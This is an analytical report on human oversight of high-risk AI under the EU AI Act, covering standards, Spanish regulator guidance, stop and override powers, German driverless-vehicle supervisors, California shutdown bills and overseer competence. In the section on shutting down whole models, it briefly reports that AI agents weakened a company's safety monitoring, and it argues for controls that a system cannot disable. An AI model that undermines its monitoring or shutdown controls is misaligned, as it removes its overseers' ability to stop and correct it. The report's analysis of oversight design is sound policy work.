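A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could turn "commensurate" into something closer to a checklist. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Older guidance refers to the wrong part of the series. In February 2026, VDE still expected Part 1 to cover oversight (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, 2026), but Part 1 now covers only logging.

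The contents list from DIN suggests a practical document. It sorts measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and includes clauses on how quickly someone must react, on overload, and on testing for automation bias. One clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Estonia's expert asked a similar question in 2021 about intervention that is necessary but impossible. Another clause, on measures left to the deployer, is headed "Limitations on residual risk". If that clause restricts how much risk a developer may leave for the deployer's staff to catch, developers would find it harder to defend relying on a brief line in the instructions.

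The draft is aimed at a narrower group than the duty covers. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It could therefore help a software company design a caseworker's screen without giving the caseworker's office a way to measure whether its staffing is adequate.

*prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging part, a year after its consultation opened. At the same pace, the oversight part would appear in about August 2027, only four months before the duties start for Annex III uses. It could come sooner, because the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to let drafts with a positive consultation vote skip the final vote, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from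 ETUC, the trade-union confederation.

Developers would still not gain the presumption of conformity until a standard was cited in the Official Journal. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the European Commission announced the first such citation under the AI Act, for a standard on quality management, on 19 October 2026. Following that standard can show that a developer's company is well organised, but not that a caseworker can understand what the system displays.

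The way these standards are developed has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for oversight because lawmakers left open how much risk a family on benefits has to bear, and a technical committee may end up deciding it.

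### What regulators have published so far

The European Commission has not yet filled the gap. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the requirements and the duties of developers and deployers to later guidelines. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) cover Article 50, which concerns transparency rather than oversight.

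The most detailed official advice comes from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, whose non-binding guide to Article 14 assigns each measure to the developer, the deployer or both. One of the guide's two running examples is a system that proposes aid payments to families, a setting close to the welfare office. AESIA wants a public official to validate each proposal before it takes effect. It does not particularly recommend intervening after the fact for high-risk systems, because the harm may be hard to reverse.

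AESIA also lets the deployer choose the system's level of autonomy, while the developer supplies the mechanisms for each level. This arrangement suits software made to order for one ministry. But when fifty offices buy the same product, the developer has usually set the level of autonomy before any of them sees the product.

The guide's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which a function built by the developer produces deliberate mistakes, such as an aid amount that doesn't match a family's income. The official has to notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right range. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a planted mistake in live use could lead to a wrong decision in a real case. It would also have the system record what the software proposed and what the official finally did.

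The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that may help a developer or deployer show compliance. The first 24 cover the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity. For forced errors, the list includes manuals that describe the function but does not include the results, so an office could have a complete file without knowing whether its officials catch errors.

### Evidence that oversight works

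Inspectors need different evidence to check whether human oversight works than to check whether someone has been assigned to do it. The EU AI Act requires more evidence of assignment than of effectiveness.

| Evidence | What it can show | Does a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of trained overseers | Someone has the job | Yes, Article 26 |
| System logs | What the software did | Yes; the deployer keeps those it controls for at least six months |
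| Names of reviewers in the logs | Who confirmed a result | Only for remote biometric identification |
| The software's proposal next to the person's decision | When people disagree with the software | No; AESIA recommends it |
| Planted errors | What share of errors overseers catch | No; AESIA recommends them in tests |
| Override rate | How often people reject outputs | No |
| Stop drill | Whether someone can halt the system, and how fast | No; Article 14 requires only the means |
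| Checks on a sample of unflagged cases | Errors that nobody was looking for | No |

Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 flags. In the first, 100 flags are wrong and caseworkers catch 40 per cent of them. In the second, 50 are wrong and caseworkers catch 80 per cent. If both also reject 1 per cent of correct flags by mistake, each office records about 50 overrides, even though the second catches wrong flags at twice the rate. An override rate near zero over several months is a reason to look closer, because it could mean either that the software is excellent or that caseworkers have stopped reading the cases.

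Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer, but it takes many of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. If caseworkers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 54 per cent. If they catch 160 of 400, the range narrows to roughly 35 to 45 per cent. People may also try harder when they know they are being tested. An office could reduce that effect by mixing invented claimants into the ordinary queue and blocking any payment decision on them, which would also address most of AESIA's concern about live use.

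A stop drill can be as simple as the inspector asking the team leader to halt the software at ten o'clock and noting when the last automatic suspension goes out. If that happens at one in the afternoon because only the software house has the password, the office learns that its team leader can't stop the software alone, which no training certificate would have shown.

Some evidence is lost unless the system records it at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, imagines a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later the hospital can prove the override, but perhaps not what the clinician saw or which version of the model produced the advice. Another contributor, Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct afterwards whether the decision was still reversible at that moment. Phiri promotes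 a framework for keeping such records and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound, because a caseworker's approval means little if the payment had already stopped when the caseworker opened the file.

### Responsibility inside the model company

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose models. Its Commitment 8 covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must assign responsibility for overseeing this risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

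None of these people has to watch a particular use. Commitment 8 counts as institutional oversight inside one company. Someone with these responsibilities might delay a model's release but would never see the file of a family whose payment has stopped, while the caseworker who does see it can't change the model.

The code would therefore be a poor substitute for Article 26, but it is more specific about resources. A model company has to provide for four responsibilities, and the Commission's study includes a detailed checklist for allocating them. The welfare office has to give its overseers "necessary support" but has no comparable checklist. This is odd, because a large model company is better placed to work out its own arrangements than a municipal benefits office.

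### Who answers when oversight fails

Critics of the split say it lets developers and deployers each shift responsibility to the other. Many deployers already take the view, "That is the vendor's job", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser who helps deployers prepare. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to carry out or enforce human oversight, or who exactly the person in the loop is.

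The last point is too sweeping, because Article 26 makes the deployer choose the person who oversees the system. McClune is more accurate on enforcement. After a few hundred wrong suspensions, the software company can point to its instruction that a trained person must examine every flag, the office can reply that the screen showed only a number, and both claims may be true.

Defenders of the split usually argue that only the deployer knows the context. The office knows that its claimants have no savings and that a manager takes two days to sign a reversal. A developer in another country doesn't know this, and would probably set staffing levels badly if it had to do so for every customer. That is a good reason to leave rosters to the office, but a weaker reason to let the developer not disclose the conditions its measures need, such as the number of files per day at which its own testers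 began to miss errors.

The developer can also see patterns of error that no single office can. An error that affects one decision in 50,000 will appear about once every five months in an office that makes 10,000 decisions a month, but ten times a month across fifty such offices. The Act requires developers to monitor their systems after sale and deployers to pass on information where relevant, so the developer can spot the pattern if the offices record and report their corrections.

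The developer and the office have separate legal duties, and neither can hand its duty to the other. The developer must make effective oversight possible and the office must staff it, so an authority can find both in breach over the same suspensions. Breaches are hard to prove, but the authority could gather evidence by planting errors in two similar sets of files and having the office's caseworkers check one set at two minutes per file and the other at ten. If they catch most errors at ten minutes and few at two, the workload is the more likely cause of the missed errors. If they miss most errors at both speeds, the authority should examine the screen and the training.

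## The authority to override, stop or alter a system

A caseworker who catches a wrong flag needs the power to reject it. That helps one family, but if the same fault affects a whole district, someone has to halt the software, change it or stop using it for good. An office may give each of those powers to a different person.

### Five powers

| Power | Who usually holds it | What the system must allow | Risk that justifies it |
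|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to use the system for a case | Caseworker | Staff can decide a claim without a score | The case is unlike those the developer tested |
| Override one output | Caseworker | The correction reaches the payment system | An error in a single case |
| Halt the system | Team leader, sometimes any caseworker | A stop that also covers queued actions and ends in a safe state | Errors spread faster than people can correct them one by one |
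| Change its settings or limits | Manager or technician, within the developer's limits | Adjustable settings, a log of changes and a way back | A recurring fault with a known cause in a system that otherwise works |
| Withdraw it from service | Head of the office, developer or public authority | Records the office can keep, and a way to do the work without the software | Serious harm that nobody can correct |

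Declining to use a system is different from overriding it. A caseworker who overrides a fraud score of 87 has already seen the score, which may have influenced how they read the file. To decline to use the system, they must be able to decide the claim before seeing any of its output.

Organisations tend to let only senior staff use powers that affect many people. That makes sense for changing or withdrawing a system, but often not for halting it. Suppose the software suspends 20 payments an hour, a fault makes half of those suspensions wrong, and the only manager who can stop it is away for two working days. If the software runs eight hours a day, 160 families wrongly lose their payments before the manager returns.

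Suppose any caseworker can halt the software until the team leader has checked it, which takes two hours, and nine out of ten halts are false alarms. Over ten halts, the false alarms delay 360 suspensions by two hours each, while the one justified halt spares most of the 160 families. Unless two more hours of payments are very expensive, the office should let any caseworker halt the software.

### What Article 14 enables

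Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act covers declining to use a system or overriding its output, and Article 14(4)(e) covers stopping the system. In its guide, AESIA treats these two points as the ones that determine the level of human oversight.

Under point (d), an overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Disregarding a flag leaves the payment unchanged, overriding it replaces it with the caseworker's decision, and reversing it undoes an action already taken. Reversal is the weakest of the three, because restoring a payment doesn't withdraw an eviction notice the landlord has already sent.

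Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so it lets a caseworker set the software aside for one or several claims. The caseworker still depends on the deployer, the developer or an authority to retire it.

Point (e) requires that overseers can "intervene in the operation" of a system or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Intervening could include changing a setting, which would make point (e) the closest Article 14 comes to granting a power to alter a system. But because the two options are joined by "or", a developer that supplies only a stop button can argue that it has complied. AESIA also accepts a deactivation procedure instead of a button. This may work as well if staff can carry it out fast enough to keep up with the system.

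Article 14 gives a caseworker no right to intervene against a manager's wishes. If a manager forbids overrides, the office is in breach of Article 26, but the caseworker has no remedy under Article 14.

*Recital 73*, in the Act's non-binding preamble, is more helpful about timing. It describes mechanisms that help an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene" as essential where appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A screen that warns of an unusual rise in flags from one district would do this, whereas with only a stop button the team leader would have to notice the rise unaided.

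### When stopping is dangerous

A halt must end in a safe state because a system's effects continue after its software stops. Suppose the fraud software suspends a payment when it flags a claim and releases the payment once a second check clears the claim. If the team leader stops the software between those two steps, it suspends no more payments, but the payments it has already suspended stay suspended. To halt safely, the software would have to cancel the pending suspensions before it stops. The developer can build that only if it knows that the office wants payments to continue by default.

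In medicine, the safe state can depend on the patient's condition. AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump that proposes the wrong dose because of a faulty sensor, with no doctor checking. Switching the pump off is the right response if the patient's blood sugar is low. If blood sugar is high, several hours without insulin can cause a life-threatening condition, particularly in type 1 diabetes. A fixed background dose that a doctor has set in advance may be safer than no insulin, but not for a patient whose blood sugar is falling. The pump therefore needs more than one fallback, and the patient needs to know which one is in use.

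In grid control, staff also have limited time to act after a halt. Suppose software adjusts power stations to match supply to demand, and halting it freezes their last settings. If demand is rising by 50 megawatts a minute and other automatic reserves can cover 600, the frozen settings are safe for about 12 minutes. Staff must take over or start a backup controller within that time. If the only person who remembers the manual procedure is 40 minutes away, staff can stop the software but have no safe way to run the grid without it.

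The case for letting anyone stop an AI system is weaker when the system helps run a power grid, because a false alarm may be as dangerous as a missed fault. A grid operator might let only trained control-room staff trigger a full stop and let others trigger a partial one, such as blocking new commands from the software while a conventional controller takes over. High-risk systems therefore don't always need a stop that is easier to trigger, but staff do need to rehearse using it.

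### The duty to suspend

Article 26(5) turns the deployer's power to halt into a duty. The welfare office must suspend use if it has reason to think the software may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform, without undue delay, the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which regulates products on sale. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

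The office needs a reason rather than proof, but ordinary errors don't necessarily meet even this fairly low threshold. The Act takes its definition of a risk from EU product law, which requires the potential harm to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Software that wrongly flags 5 per cent of claims, as its instructions predict, may stay within that limit, but it probably exceeds it if the rate for single parents has quadrupled since the last update.

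A manager may be tempted to wait for more evidence, because suspending the software creates a backlog and the notice may bring an inspector to the office. The office could reduce that temptation by setting a trigger in advance, such as suspending the software whenever more than a fifth of the flags that staff check in a week are wrong. Whoever makes the decision would then be applying a rule rather than personally judging the software to be faulty.

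Article 26(5) contains no exception for systems that are dangerous to suspend. A deployer that uses AI to control a power grid or a hospital's infusion pumps should therefore arrange a fallback before it starts using the system. Without one, it may have to choose at short notice between breaching the Act and causing an accident. Article 26(5) also sets no conditions for resuming use, so a deployer could restart the system on the developer's verbal assurance alone.

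Suspending the system is temporary, but the office can also stop using it permanently. A developer that finds its system in breach of the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and market surveillance authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall. These authorities can protect people at all fifty offices that bought the software, but they are further from the first wrong suspension than anyone else with a power to act.

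### Why altering is harder than stopping

If someone has designed and tested the safe state, the office knows roughly what will happen after the team leader halts the software. A manager who changes a setting, however, in effect creates a new system that nobody has tested.

Suppose the software flags any claim that scores 70 or more, but it misreads a field on the new claim form and adds 30 points to some honest claims. The manager raises the threshold to 80. An honest claim that should score 55 scores 85 and is still flagged, while a fraudulent claim that scores 75 now goes through. Enough wrong flags disappear to suggest that the change has worked, but the fault remains and the software detects less fraud.

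The change also makes the developer's test results less useful, because the office can't tell from an accuracy figure for a threshold of 70 how many errors to expect at 80. It can also affect other systems. If an audit team uses the number of flags to decide which districts to visit, it may stop visiting the district with the faulty scores.

An unplanned change could also make the welfare office the system's developer under Article 25. Belgium's 2021 proposal for the Council of Europe treaty combined disabling a system and changing its functionality in a single power, which would have hidden the difference between them.

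The best solution is for the developer to test a range of settings and include that range in its original assessment. The office could then move the threshold between 65 and 85, cap the number of suspensions per day and exclude a whole district, but would need the developer's approval for anything else. This would let a team leader reduce the harm within minutes while the developer looked for the cause. The software should save the previous settings, since undoing a bad change is usually the fastest way to deal with it.

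### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has assigned these powers unusually precisely for driverless vehicles. Its road traffic act, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), last amended in May 2026, allows such vehicles on public roads within approved areas. Each needs a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't steer, and the vehicle must be able to drive without the supervisor's constant attention. (A separate ordinance from 2025 deals with people who drive vehicles remotely.)

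A driverless shuttle behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line can pass only by breaking a traffic rule. In that situation, it must enter a "minimal-risk state" by stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the scene. The supervisor must assess the proposal, and must approve it if the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic.

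In some situations that the shuttle can't handle, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre. The shuttle must check it and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and enter the minimal-risk state. This reverses the usual relationship between overseer and system, but it seems sensible because the supervisor may be watching slightly delayed video when the shuttle's sensors have just detected a cyclist.

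The supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the shuttle at any time, and its software cannot refuse. Allowing software to refuse a dangerous instruction to act, but never an instruction to stop, is a good rule for many other systems. It would need adjusting for the insulin pump, because stopping the pump also has consequences.

Deactivation may not stop the shuttle immediately, however, because the shuttle brings itself to the minimal-risk state and may have to drive some distance to a suitable place. If the driving software has failed, the stop may depend on the faulty part unless the manufacturer has built the stopping function separately. The supervisor's express duty to deactivate arises when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and the supervisor may also miss a fault that the vehicle doesn't detect. The passengers' power to stop the shuttle is therefore a safety measure too.

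German law requires the shuttle to enter the minimal-risk state by itself if the radio link to the supervisor fails. Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require a system to stop when human oversight is lost, so fraud software could go on suspending payments through a holiday weekend when nobody is at work to stop it.

An accompanying ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the supervisor's qualifications. The supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, complete the manufacturer's training, and hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Applicants must also submit a certificate of good conduct and their driving record, and more than three penalty points disqualify them. Supervisors may use assistants with at least three years'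 experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train the assistants at least once a year and test them on simulated breakdowns.

The ordinance also covers restarting, which Article 26(5) of the AI Act does not. Before ending a minimal-risk state, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, someone qualified must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is repaired. But if the stationary shuttle is a hazard, for instance on a level crossing, the operator must remove it at once and investigate afterwards using the stored data.

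Supervisors can't alter the vehicle. Once the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) has granted the operating permit, it must approve any later change before anyone uses the changed vehicle. The KBA must revoke the permit if it can't rule out a danger to life or limb. The authority responsible for the operating area must revoke its approval if there is no longer a guarantee that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres. A company that challenges either decision in court must keep its vehicles off the road in the meantime. An operator that lets its supervision lapse therefore loses the right to run the service, which is a stronger incentive than a possible fine.

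It is too early to know how well this works in heavy use. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service, reports that nobody had introduced driverless vehicles in significant numbers by May 2026. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom asked for technical supervision to be made workable at scale. The ordinance's rules on supervisors don't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. One supervisor can probably answer every request from three shuttles promptly, but with thirty shuttles, a burst water main could produce ten requests at once.

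### Shutting down a whole model

California's legislature tried to require developers of the most capable models to be able to stop them. Its bill SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the capability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for their customers' models.

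The drafters required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but did not require a safe state. They also limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, since a company can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. That is a fair criticism of the bill as a whole, but less so of the shutdown clause. A developer can't know every setting in which customers use its model. A fault in the model can appear in all of them on the same day, and a customer such as a welfare office can halt only its own software.

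A year later California enacted SB 53, which dropped the duty to build a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company decides whether its framework includes a shutdown procedure, but it can face penalties for ignoring one that it includes. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes injury or death. Developers must not retaliate against employees who disclose serious dangers.

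A power to stop or limit a system works only if the system cannot disable it. The preamble to the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report both call for constraints that a system cannot override. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A stop button gives weak protection if it is software that the agent can change. It is safer to place the control outside the agent's permissions, for example by letting the team leader cut the connection to the payment system.

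### Why people don't use the authority they have

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists common assumptions about oversight, including that people have the authority to decide and a proper mechanism to override the system. An office can meet both conditions on paper without anyone intervening in practice.

Rank is one reason staff may hesitate to stop a system. The person overseeing the software is often among the most junior staff, while the director who bought it may have promised the minister savings. A caseworker who halts it even briefly is publicly questioning the director's decision to buy it. If each override also needs a manager's signature, the caseworker has to repeat the argument for every file.

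Targets can discourage overrides even if nobody intends it. Suppose a caseworker must deal with 60 flags in an eight-hour day. Accepting a flag takes 5 minutes, and rejecting one takes 25 because the caseworker has to write down the reasons. Accepting all 60 would take 300 minutes, leaving 180. Each rejection adds 20 minutes, so the caseworker has time for nine. If 12 flags are wrong and the caseworker spots every one, they must still accept three of them or miss the target. An inspector might not notice the problem, because the caseworker is trained, has full authority and overrides 15 per cent of flags.

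*Fear of blame* also encourages caseworkers to accept flags. A caseworker who accepts a wrong flag can share the blame with the software, but one who rejects a flag on a claim that later proves fraudulent bears it alone. An office can reduce this imbalance by requiring reasons for accepting flags as well as for rejecting them, and by reviewing both kinds of mistake. This takes time, but it stops acceptance from being the easier option.

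German law deals with part of the problem through liability. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, the law presumes that a driver is at fault after an accident, but doesn't presume this of a technical supervisor. The vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Supervisors can still be liable if they negligently breach a duty, but they have less reason than drivers to avoid every decision that might later look bad.

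### Protecting the overseer

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further and protects overseers' jobs. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery services, that use software to assign work and judge the people who do it. Article 10 requires these platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

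The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the AI Act also requires competence, training and authority. However, the Act gives overseers no comparable job protection. This difference matters most when an overseer's correction is right but expensive. If an overseer at a delivery company reinstates 200 couriers whose accounts the software had selected for closure, the directive prohibits the company from punishing the overseer for it. Withholding a bonus because the overrides made the overseer miss a target could also count as adverse treatment, though a court would have to decide. The company could still claim that it dismissed the overseer for another reason, which the overseer may find hard to disprove.

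The directive also requires a platform to act if oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed someone's rights. The platform must take the necessary steps to prevent a repetition, including, where appropriate, changing the system or ceasing to use it. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

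Few overseers have this protection yet. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Haász (2026) reported two days later in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

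The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine those that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

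Even where a country is late in transposing the directive, other laws may already forbid platforms to automate dismissals. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. But such penalties protect drivers, not the overseer who tried to stop the software. A directive generally doesn't bind a private company until national law implements it. If a delivery company in Berlin dismisses an overseer for overriding too many suspensions, the overseer can't enforce Article 10 against it directly. German courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An overseer in Tallinn should be able to rely on Estonia's new law.

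## The competence required of overseers

An overseer who can halt a system without risking their job still has to recognise when to halt it. EU lawmakers described the power to intervene in some detail, but they covered the knowledge needed to use it mostly in one short phrase.

### Competence, training and authority

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The same three words appear in the two-person rule for remote biometric identification and in the Platform Work Directive.

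Competence is what a person can do, training is what someone has taught them, and authority is what the organisation lets them do. A caseworker may take a two-day course on the fraud software and still miss most of its wrong flags, while a colleague with twenty years in benefits may catch most of them without the course. Because the article lists competence and training separately, the welfare office can't use a certificate of attendance to prove to an inspector that the first caseworker is competent.

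The Act's preamble does not clearly separate competence, training and authority. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, the competence that overseers need includes enough AI literacy, training and authority to do the job. Read literally, that makes authority part of competence, but caseworkers are no less able because a manager forbids them to override the system. The article is binding and the recital is not, so it seems better to keep the terms separate. The recital usefully adds that an overseer needs to understand AI as well as benefit claims.

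Neither text names a qualification or a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to set standards for judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. It adds that research on other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, has found oversight requirements particularly hard to implement and test. An inspector is therefore likely to start with training records, which are easy to check but show only one of the three things the article requires.

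### What Article 14(4) expects a person to understand

Article 14(4) requires the developer to supply the system to the deployer in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. The deployer must then find people who can use what the developer provides. Oversight depends on both, because a well-designed screen is of little help to someone who doesn't know the benefit rules, and even an expert can do little with a number without explanation.

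Point (a) requires overseers to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to be able to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic aid needs to know, for example, that the developer tested it only on adults or that metal implants set off false alarms, but not how many layers its neural network has. To notice unexpected performance, overseers also need to know how the system normally performs. A caseworker who knows that the software normally flags 5 per cent of claims will wonder why it flags 12 per cent one morning. AESIA wants officials who grant aid to see, in plain language, how accurate the system's predictions have been and whether it makes similar predictions for similar families.

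Point (b), on *automation bias*, is harder to apply because it requires a state of mind. A caseworker can know the definition of automation bias and still accept flags without reading them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act and question whether requiring awareness is enough when design and working conditions also cause it. Their doubt seems justified. An inspector can check whether the screen carries a warning, but staff soon stop noticing one that appears on every file. AESIA's answer is to train staff in the process that the system supports and make clear that the final decision is theirs.

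Point (c) requires *correct interpretation* of the output, which depends on where someone uses the system. Suppose, using invented figures, that the diagnostic aid marks 90 per cent of the mammograms that show cancer and wrongly marks 10 per cent of those that don't. In a screening programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, it marks 54 women with cancer and 994 without, so about 5 per cent of its marks are right. In a clinic for women with a suspicious lump, 1,500 of 10,000 might have cancer. There it marks 1,350 women with cancer and 850 without, so about 61 per cent of its marks are right. A radiologist who moves from the clinic to the screening programme and keeps reading the marks the same way will call back far too many healthy women.

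The caseworker's fraud score of 87 raises a similar problem. It could mean an 87 per cent chance of fraud, or only that the claim looks more suspicious than 87 per cent of others. If the score is a ranking and 2 in 100 claims are fraudulent, at least 11 of the 13 most suspicious claims in every hundred are honest. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools available, and AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which tell the overseer what would have changed the result. For example, if the caseworker is told that the software would not have flagged the claim had the rent matched the lease, they can check the rent.

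### AI literacy after the 2026 amendments

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the Act is broader, because it covers AI systems of every risk level. It applies to staff who use the post-sorting software as well as those who handle fraud flags. AI literacy means roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) notes that the duty can extend to contractors and service providers who work under the organisation's remit.

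The AI literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page. In its original form, which Springlex reproduces, developers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission didn't define "sufficient" strictly, but its *AI literacy questions and answers* suggested that organisations ask what their people already know, what else they should know, and in which sector and for what purpose they use the system. The Commission required no certificate, and an internal record of training would do, according to *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the training vendor Provimedia.

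In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from organisations and to promote AI literacy itself, together with national governments. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission expected this to save businesses €222.75 million, more than half of the €429.5 million a year it hoped to save with all its changes to the Act. The EU's data protection bodies opposed the change, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the requirement for a sufficient level of AI literacy.

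Under the compromise lawmakers reached, developers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff since 27 July 2026. They must still consider the context of use and the people on whom they use the system, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the amending regulation, a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

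The legal change is smaller than it may look, since the old duty already required only best efforts. But the old text set a sufficient level as the target, so an authority could have argued that a ten-minute video left the welfare office's staff below it. Now the office can reply that the video supported their development.

The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, and the sentence about not guaranteeing a level of AI literacy applies only to the obligation in Article 4. A deployer therefore can't use it to excuse an overseer who doesn't understand the fraud score. Overseers of high-risk systems must have the necessary competence, while other staff need only receive support. This is a reasonable way to match effort to risk, but Article 26 won't apply to the fraud software until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's only general rule on what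 the caseworker should know.

### Three kinds of competence

"Competence" in Article 26(2) covers at least three abilities that people acquire in different ways and lose at different speeds.

| | Radiologist with a diagnostic aid | Caseworker with a fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Can read the scan without the aid | Knows the benefit rules and the innocent reasons for odd-looking claims |
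| Knowledge of the system | Knows which patients and scanners it handles badly, and how often its marks are right in this clinic | Knows what the score measures, which form fields it misreads and the normal rate of flags |
| Skill at intervening | Can set the aid aside within minutes in an emergency | Can halt a payment run before it finishes |

*Knowledge of the field* lets the radiologist form her own opinion from the same image the aid analysed. The caseworker is in a weaker position, because fraud is seldom visible in a claim file and the proof may lie with a bank or an employer. But the caseworker can often recognise an innocent explanation, such as seasonal work when a fruit picker's income triples every August. An office that replaces experienced caseworkers with temporary staff loses this knowledge, even if it trains the new staff thoroughly in the software.

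*Knowledge of the system* matters more to the caseworker, who can't check an output directly and so has to rely on knowing when the software tends to fail. This knowledge also goes out of date fastest, because an update can remove one fault and introduce another.

*Skill at intervening* comes from practice, and overseers need it more when they have less time to act. A radiologist reading a routine screening image can look again tomorrow, but if a patient may be having a stroke, she has minutes to decide whether the aid has missed a blocked artery. The caseworker rarely has to hurry over one file, but the team leader must act quickly if flags surge at half past five and the office's computers suspend the payments at six. An overseer who needs an hour to find the stop procedure is hardly overseeing the system "effectively", even though points (a) to (c) of Article 14(4) don't mention speed.

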